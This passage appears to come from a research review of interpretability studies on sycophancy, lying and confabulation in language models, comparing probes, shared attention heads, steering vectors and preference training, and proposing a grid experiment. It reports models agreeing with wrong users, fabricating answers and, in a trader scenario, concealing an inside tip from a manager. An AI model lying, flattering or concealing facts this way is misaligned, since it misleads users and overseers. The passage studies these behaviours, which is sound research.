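Pandey also trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to be less sycophantic, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In half of the 1,000 pairs, the user gave a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrected it. In the other half, the user was right and the preferred reply agreed, so a model that always disagreed would have failed on those pairs.

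Further training might change a model's activations regardless of what it teaches. As a control, Pandey gave each model sham training with the same prompts and number of updates, but randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers so that the pairs taught nothing consistent. Pandey then repeated the probe-transfer test from wrong users to false statements. Before the test, Pandey had decided to treat a change in AUROC of up to 0.05 as equivalent to no change.

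| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | AUROC before | AUROC after training against sycophancy | AUROC after sham training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma, while probe transfer stayed within the margin that counted as no change. The evidence is firmer for Mistral, because Gemma's probe began only 0.174 above chance. A loss of 0.05 would have stayed within that margin despite removing more than a quarter of the probe's useful signal. Gemma's probe actually lost about 15% of that signal.

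The sham control adds limited evidence. It would have been essential if probe transfer had fallen, because it could have shown whether training in general was the cause. Randomly swapped preferences largely cancel out, so the sham-trained models may hardly differ from the originals. Training the models to prefer something unrelated, such as shorter answers, would be a harder test. Pandey also reports no sycophancy rates for the sham-trained models.

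The training also adjusted only small add-on matrices in the attention layers and didn't change the feed-forward neurons. Full post-training usually changes far more of a model, so it could still cause the larger drops of 0.12 and 0.15 that Ying and colleagues found in Llama.

Pandey reports that the training linked the two behaviours more closely. Ablating the sycophancy direction widened the lying gap by 11% in the original Mistral, but the same ablation narrowed the gap by 18% after training. Ablating the true/false direction reduced sycophancy by 14% before training and 22% after. The sycophancy figures probably measure the gap between Mistral's responses to wrong and right users, because a 22% reduction in a 2% agreement rate would be less than half a percentage point.

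### Hallucination neurons before post-training

In their study of confabulation, Gao and colleagues took classifiers that had identified H-neurons in six chat models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and applied them, without retraining, to the base versions. The classifiers predicted wrong answers well above chance in all six base models and on all three sets of questions, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Post-training therefore did not create the association between these neurons and errors.

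Gao and colleagues also measured how much post-training changed each neuron's input and output weights, then ranked all the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1), so the average rank is 0.5. The H-neurons in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B averaged about 0.97, which puts them among the neurons that post-training changed least. In the Gemma and Llama models, the H-neurons averaged above 0.58. The difference from 0.5 is statistically significant but may be small.

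A neuron with unchanged weights can still behave differently if earlier layers send it different inputs or later layers use its output differently. Gao and colleagues didn't scale the neurons in the base models. The neurons predicted errors before post-training, but they may have affected sycophancy only afterwards.

### Whether all the findings can be true

The studies compared different things at different stages:

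| Researchers | Stages compared | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Base to chat | How well truth probes detect answers switched to match a user | Worse after post-training in Llama; less clear in Qwen |
| Du and colleagues | Base to chat | The true/false direction | Nearly unchanged |
| Gao and colleagues | Base to chat | Neurons that predict wrong answers | Still predictive; weights changed little |
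| Pandey | Chat to revised chat | Heads that respond both to wrong users and to false statements | Similar overlap |
| Pandey | Chat to chat trained against sycophancy | How well a probe for wrong users detects false statements | Nearly unchanged |

These results are compatible. Both 70B comparisons end at the same chat model, Llama-3.3-70B, but Ying and colleagues start from the base model, while Pandey starts from Llama-3.1-70B. The separation that Ying and colleagues found could have happened before Llama-3.1-70B was finished, in which case Pandey's comparison would miss it. Testing the truth probes on Llama-3.1-70B would show whether the separation was already there.

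Post-training can also change the directions of a head's output differences without changing the head's rank. Suppose the difference in a head's output between false and true statements is (4, 0), and between wrong and right users it is (4, 1). The cosine is 0.97. If post-training changes the second difference to (1, 4), the cosine falls to 0.24, but the vector's length stays the same. Pandey ranks heads by that length, so the head would keep its place on both lists. Jain and colleagues describe a similar combination in Gemma-2, where different forms of sycophancy have separable representations but rely largely on overlapping circuitry.

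Another explanation for the conflict, from Pandey, is that ordinary probes overfit to details of each task, while directions computed by subtracting averages capture what the tasks share. But Pandey's own transfer result of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B came from an ordinary probe, a logistic regression on the full activations. And stronger regularisation, which should reduce overfitting and so remove the separation, instead made it appear in the Qwen models.

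The difference in how the two papers define sycophancy probably matters more. Pandey's probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has replied, and detects whether the user is wrong. Ying and colleagues use the reply to test whether the model has abandoned its own answer. A chat model could still recognise that a user is wrong but no longer represent an answer as false once it has switched to it.

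The studies seem to conflict partly because of which models they tested. Pandey did not test probe transfer in any Llama model, where Ying and colleagues found the clearest separation. Pandey did measure the cosine between the directions for sycophancy and the true/false contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. It was 0.44, not far above the 0.38 that shuffled labels can produce. Both studies therefore suggest a weak link in that model.

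### What remains after training away one behaviour

After Pandey's preference training, a model was much less sycophantic and could still distinguish false claims from true ones. This is reassuring if the error signal limits sycophancy, as it seems to in Llama-3.3-70B.

However, none of these studies measured how often a model lies after training against sycophancy, and nobody counted made-up answers before and after. Probes still transfer after the training, but this transfer concerns how the model represents false claims, and an honest model needs that representation as much as a dishonest one.

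Preference training could change how often a model lies even if its examples don't target lying, because it can change untargeted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the sycophancy of OLMo-3-7B more than doubled during DPO. It also reports results for 15 models trained on pairs in which one model wrote the preferred answers and another wrote the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first writer was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for such increases, which is that sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's highest-scoring ones. Lying could increase or decrease in the same way if the preferred answers are dishonest more often or less often than the rejected ones.

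Training can affect one form of sycophancy without affecting another. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in a prompt, but that the tendency to give in to a later challenge mostly arises in post-training. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released chat models gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Ying's and Pandey's before-and-after comparisons both put the user's claim in the first message, so they don't test giving in to a later challenge, the form of sycophancy that post-training seems to add.

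## What shared heads, similar directions and successful steering can prove

Researchers who say that lying and sycophancy share a mechanism may mean that the same attention heads take part in both, that the heads write the same direction, or that an intervention derived from one behaviour changes the other. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Pandey makes this point about heads and directions. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

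### Three toy models

Three hypothetical models each have two attention heads and an activation of two numbers. An experimenter finds that lying has the direction (1, 0) and steers by subtracting it from the activation.

| Toy model | When lying | When sycophantic | What produces the false answer | After subtracting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared heads only | Head 1 writes (1, 0) | Head 1 writes (0, 1) | Lying: the first number reaches 1. Sycophancy: the second does | Lying stops, sycophancy continues |
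| Shared direction only | Head 1 writes (1, 0) | Head 2 writes (1, 0) | Lying: the first number reaches 1. Sycophancy: a later layer copies the user's answer | Lying stops, sycophancy continues |
| Shared effect only | Head 1 writes (1, 0) | Head 2 writes (0, 1) | Both: the sum of the two numbers reaches 1 | Both stop |

In the last model, subtracting (1, 0) from the sycophantic activation (0, 1) gives (−1, 1). The sum of the coordinates falls from 1 to 0, so the model stops giving in, even though the two behaviours use different heads and orthogonal directions.

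The result also depends on the type of intervention. Switching off head 1 in the shared-heads model would stop both behaviours. In the shared-effect model, ablating (1, 0) instead of subtracting it would leave sycophancy unchanged, because (0, 1) has no component along (1, 0).

In Gemma-3-27B, Pandey found that sycophancy and the true/false contrast shared 8 of their top 15 heads, about 70 times the number expected by chance, but the directions those tasks produced in the top heads had an average cosine of only 0.06. The heads overlap because those in the model's first layer write vectors about 100 times longer than heads elsewhere, so they dominate a ranking by size whatever the task. Pandey therefore left the model out of the head-by-head analysis.

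### One overlap read as separation, another as sharing

Genadi and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that 32% of the top 32 heads for sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B were also in the top 32 for truthfulness, and concluded that the two mechanisms are largely separate. Pandey found overlaps of 40% to 87% between sycophancy and the true/false contrast, and concluded that the two share a circuit.

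The percentages are not directly comparable, because lists that cover more of a model overlap more by chance. The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page gives the model 34 layers with 8 heads each, or 272 heads. Two random lists of 32 would share 3.8 heads on average (32 × 32/272), so an overlap of about 10 is 2.7 times chance. Multiples of chance are hard to compare as well. Identical lists would score 8.5 in Genadi's experiment and 40 in Pandey's experiment on Phi-4. A fairer scale puts chance at 0% and identical lists at 100%:

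overlap above chance = (shared heads − heads expected by chance) / (length of list − heads expected by chance)

| Comparison | Model | List length and total heads | Shared | Expected by chance | Multiple of chance | Overlap above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi: sycophancy and truthfulness | Gemma-3-4B | 32 of 272 | about 10 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 22% |
| Pandey's highest: sycophancy and true/false contrast | Gemma-2-2B | 15 of 208 | 13 | 1.1 | 12 | 86% |
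| Pandey's lowest: sycophancy and true/false contrast | Phi-4 | 40 of 1,600 | 16 | 1.0 | 16 | 38% |
| Pandey's control: sycophancy and a task with no judgement of correctness | Gemma-2-2B | 15 of 208 | 5 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 28% |

Genadi's overlap is below Pandey's lowest overlap and slightly below Pandey's control. This comparison is rough because the models and ranking methods differ, but the ten shared heads could easily reflect the general reuse of heads across tasks, so it is reasonable to treat them as weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

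Position in the network could also explain some of the overlap. Genadi and colleagues found their sycophancy heads mostly in the middle layers. If both of their lists came from the middle half of the model, they would share 7.5 heads by chance on average. Pandey controlled for this by shuffling heads only within their own layers, and the actual overlap was still far above chance in all eight models tested.

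Pandey's data also give a realistic ceiling for the overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, heads were ranked for the same task with two different question sets, and the two lists shared 15 of 15 heads for sycophancy and 14 of 15 for the true/false contrast. The overlap between the two tasks was nearly as high, at 13. In Llama-3.3-70B, the two question sets shared 61 of 72 heads for sycophancy and 57 for the true/false contrast, compared with 51 between the tasks. Genadi and colleagues report no such ceiling. They ranked heads by probe accuracy, and if the probes on many heads are about equally accurate, small chance differences in the data determine which heads make the list.

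Pandey blames Genadi's low overlap on differences in prompt format and says the twelve-model experiments used identical templates for both tasks. But the templates are identical only within a task. The model is asked "Am I correct?" in one task and whether a statement is true or false in the other. Pandey's heads overlapped despite that difference, so format is probably not the whole explanation. The two papers differ more in the behaviour they study, since Genadi's heads distinguish a model that gives in to doubt from one that doesn't, while Pandey's distinguish a user who is wrong from one who is right.

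### Why Pandey's probes transfer and Ying's do not

Pandey's probes for whether a user is wrong also detected false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three of four models. The sycophancy probe that Ying and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B reached only 0.60 on definitional statements. Pandey attributes the difference to overfitting in ordinary probes, but the probes that transferred were also ordinary.

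Pandey also cites a cosine of about 0.1 between the sycophancy and lying probes, but a probe can transfer well despite a low cosine. Ying's definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical statements with an ordinary cosine near zero.

The choice of examples is a better explanation. Ying and colleagues kept cases where the user was wrong only if the model then switched to the user's answer, which is probably when any error signal is weakest. Pandey kept every case where the user was wrong, including the roughly 72% in which Gemma-2-2B corrected the user, so the probe could learn from strong error signals that are mostly missing from Ying's data.

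This can't explain Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong user and still gave the best transfer. Timing may matter more in that case, because Pandey's probe reads the end of the prompt and Ying's reads the reply. In both of Pandey's tasks, the model's next word is likely to be a verdict such as "yes" or "false", so a probe could transfer by predicting that word. Since Qwen3-8B said "yes" to every wrong user, its probe must have used something else, although that could be how strongly the model favoured "yes".

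Running both methods on the same model would distinguish between these explanations. If transfer fell when the experimenter kept only the examples in which the model gave in to the user, the choice of examples would explain the difference. If transfer fell when the experimenter moved the probe from the prompt to the reply, the difference would be due to timing.

### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

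Kelkar and colleagues found similar effects from different directions. Each of their role vectors is the average activation of a model playing a role minus its average activation as an ordinary assistant. The standard sycophancy vector came from about 2,000 pairs of answers.

The test had 300 questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The score was the log-probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. The table shows how much each vector changed the score and the rate of agreement with the user. Without steering, Gemma agreed 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

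| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: score | Gemma 2 27B: agreement | Qwen 3 32B: score | Qwen 3 32B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Sceptic, added | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's advocate, added | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
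| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

On the score, the roles' average effect was 68% of the standard vector's in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Whether two effects count as equal depends on the measure. In Qwen, the judge vector had 86% of the standard vector's effect on the score but reduced agreement by only about a fifth as much.

The role vectors are nearly orthogonal to the standard vector (all cosines are below 0.17 in absolute value), but they could still share a mechanism with it, as in the toy model with only a shared effect. A small shared component could also matter, because later layers might respond strongly to it. For example, a role vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.17 has a component of 0.17 along the standard vector.

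The signs of the cosines in Gemma are evidence against that last possibility. The standard vector points towards sycophancy, and the three role vectors had cosines of zero or above with it. Adding a role vector therefore moved Gemma slightly towards sycophancy along the standard vector, or not at all. Sycophancy still fell, probably because of the part of the role vector perpendicular to the standard vector.

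The similar effects don't prove a shared mechanism either. A role might reduce agreement by making the model more inclined to argue, while the standard vector might reduce it by making the model give the user's opinion less weight. In Qwen, random vectors produced 39% of the standard vector's change in score. Random directions also had a sizeable effect on fabrication in Luikham's experiment.

Similar directions can also have different effects. In Gemma, the vectors for a judge and a peacekeeper had a cosine of 0.65, yet steering with the judge vector reduced agreement by 9.3 points, while steering with the peacekeeper vector at the same strength raised it by 1.8. That cosine is higher than the one between sycophancy and the true/false contrast in four of the six models for which Pandey reports it.

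A behaviour doesn't have one correct steering vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on five traits and found that many geometrically distinct vectors had the same effect on behaviour. Suppose *v* controls sycophancy, *a* and *b* have no effect on it, and all three vectors are orthogonal and equally long. Then *v* + *a* and *v* + *b* control sycophancy equally well, but their cosine is only 0.5. The cosine between a lying vector and a sycophancy vector therefore depends partly on which of many possible vectors each method found.

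Even exactly orthogonal directions can affect each other. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two orthogonal refusal directions changed how strongly the model expressed the other. They propose a stricter test that treats two directions as independent only if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged.

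Interference can also occur when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, which can't all be at right angles. If they are 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If lying and sycophancy were two of these concepts, subtracting one unit of lying would add half a unit of sycophancy, and an experimenter would see transfer between unrelated behaviours. Real models have thousands of dimensions but may represent far more concepts than that.

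### Yes-saying, incoherence and backup heads

Ablating the sycophancy direction raised Gemma-2-27B's agreement with wrong users from 10.5% to 100% in Pandey's test. A model that answers "yes" to every question would also score 100%. Ruling that out requires questions where agreeing with the user means answering "no".

Shkolnikov shows how large a bias towards one word can be. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B played a trader who had acted on an inside tip, and a manager then asked them about the source. Both models were more inclined to conceal the tip when the manager didn't already know about it. The increase was 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen if concealing meant answering "No", but only 8 points and 1 point if it meant answering "Yes".

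These numbers can be interpreted as a shift towards concealment plus a shift towards the word "No", which add up under one wording and partly cancel under the other. The shift towards concealment would then be 33.5 points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen, and the shift towards "No" would be 25.5 and 12. Nearly half of the effect under the first wording could therefore come from a preference for the word "No". Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Gemma 2 27B favoured option A 93% of the time in a test by Kelkar and colleagues, who therefore showed every question with the options in both orders.

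Steering that makes a model incoherent can look as if it reduces sycophancy, because an incoherent model picks each of two options about half the time. Qwen 3 32B agreed with users 84% of the time before steering, so making it incoherent would look like a 34-point fall in sycophancy, a larger fall than the standard vector produced. Kelkar and colleagues flagged cases of incoherence, including one in which a pacifist vector made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth".

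Accuracy checks can fail for the same reason. Pandey reports that switching off the shared heads left Qwen3-8B's factual accuracy unchanged at 50%. Guessing would give the same score on a balanced true/false test, so the model had no measurable knowledge to lose.

Backup components can make an important head look irrelevant, as Pandey suggests happened in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They may also matter in Qwen3-8B, where setting the shared heads to zero cut agreement with wrong users by 61 points, but replacing their output with its average left agreement at 100%. Pandey attributes the second result to the 100% starting rate, but agreement could still have fallen from there. Backup heads may have maintained agreement after the milder intervention, averaging, or zeroing may have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

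Recording what the other heads write before and after an ablation would help show whether they compensate for it. If they write more along the relevant direction afterwards, they are compensating. Some backup heads may have been active all along, and researchers can find those by switching off larger and larger groups of heads.

### From a false answer to a mechanism

Shkolnikov's warnings about false outputs suggest three requirements for claiming that a model has a deceptive mechanism. The model's probabilities must favor the false answer before sampling, this preference must depend on whether the answer would mislead someone, and the strategy must be the model's own. Claiming that a model lies in the weaker sense requires only the first, plus evidence of what the model represents.

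One of Shkolnikov's experiments shows why a model's preference between true and false answers has to be measured directly. The models read a 20-line equipment log and were asked how many entries were of a certain type. The sampling settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, and false answers occurred even when the model favoured the true one. An intervention that only made a model's choices more random could therefore raise lying, sycophancy and confabulation together. Comparing the scores of the true and false answers would show whether this had happened.

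An incentive in the prompt does not necessarily explain a lie either. Telling the trader to maximise returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profit. If Gemma had been pursuing profit, the instruction should have reduced this preference when concealment forfeited the profit, but the preference still rose by 3 points. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did poorly on questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs. Experiments on uninstructed lying need these comprehension checks, as well as versions in which the incentive favours honesty.

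To show that two behaviours share a mechanism, researchers must also name the shared computation and show that both behaviours depend on it. Patching between behaviours could test this. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Sydney" in one run because a user suggested it and in another because its operator told it to lie. The experimenter copies a head's output from the sycophantic run into the lying run. If the head does the same job in both, the model should still lie, but it should stop lying when the head's output is copied from an honest run instead. If the sycophantic output also stops the lie, the head probably carries different information in the two cases.

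### A full grid experiment

Raj's grid of seven behaviours left out lying, and the other experiments fill only a few cells each. A full grid would use one model whose rates of lying, sycophancy and confabulation can all rise and fall. Llama-3.1-70B is a reasonable candidate because it agreed with 39% of wrong users in Pandey's test. It seldom fabricated without an instruction in Luikham's, so the scenarios for uninstructed lying would need stronger incentives. The columns could look like this:

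| What to measure | Example | Facts used |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | The operator asks for wrong answers about geography | Known |
| Uninstructed lying | The assistant is selling a "capital city tour" of Sydney | Known |
| Factual sycophancy | "It's Sydney, isn't it?" and "It isn't Canberra, is it?" | Known |
| Opinion sycophancy | The user prefers Sydney to Canberra, or the reverse | None needed |
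| Confabulation | A neutral question that the model always gets wrong | Unknown |
| Control: agreement with a user who is right | "It's Canberra, isn't it?" | Known |
| Control: accuracy | A neutral question about the capital | Known |
| Control: obedience | A request to answer in capital letters | Known |

The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Verify beliefs. Ask each question neutrally ten times, in several wordings and after irrelevant text as long as the test prompts. Count a fact as known if every answer is right and as unknown if every answer is wrong. Check that the model also uses the known facts, for instance by asking where to fly to visit Australia's parliament.
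2. Match the content. Use the same known facts for lying, factual sycophancy and the controls. Confabulation needs other facts, so match those by subject, type of answer and length of question.
3. Build two interventions for each behaviour, a direction to subtract and a set of heads to switch off, because the two can give different results. Where the model sometimes shows the behaviour and sometimes doesn't under the same kind of prompt, contrast those replies, so that the direction doesn't just represent the prompt.
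4. On separate questions, adjust each intervention until it halves the behaviour it came from. If none of the strengths that leave the model coherent can do this, discard the row.
5. Add control rows: at least 20 random directions of the same length, random heads from the same layers with equally large outputs, a direction for agreement in general and one for following harmless instructions.
6. Repeat the neutral questions after every intervention. Count a false answer as a lie or as factual sycophancy only if the altered model still knows the fact. Report refusals separately from correct answers.

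*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) offers a way to score the result. It fills a similar matrix with changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a behaviour occurs and the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds make it easier to compare behaviours that start at different rates. The paper then measures selectivity, how far an intervention changes only its own target, and independence, how far a target responds only to its own intervention. If subtracting the lying direction cut lying from 60% to 30% and sycophancy from 40% to 30%, their log-odds would fall by 1.25 and 0.44, a transfer of about 35%.

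The experimenter should subtract the average effect of the random directions before calculating that percentage. The direction for general agreement is a stricter control. If it lowers sycophancy as much as the lying direction does, the transfer may have little to do with lying. With 500 test questions in each column, sampling error on a rate near 50% would be about 4 points either way, which is small enough for the test to detect a 10-point fall in sycophancy.
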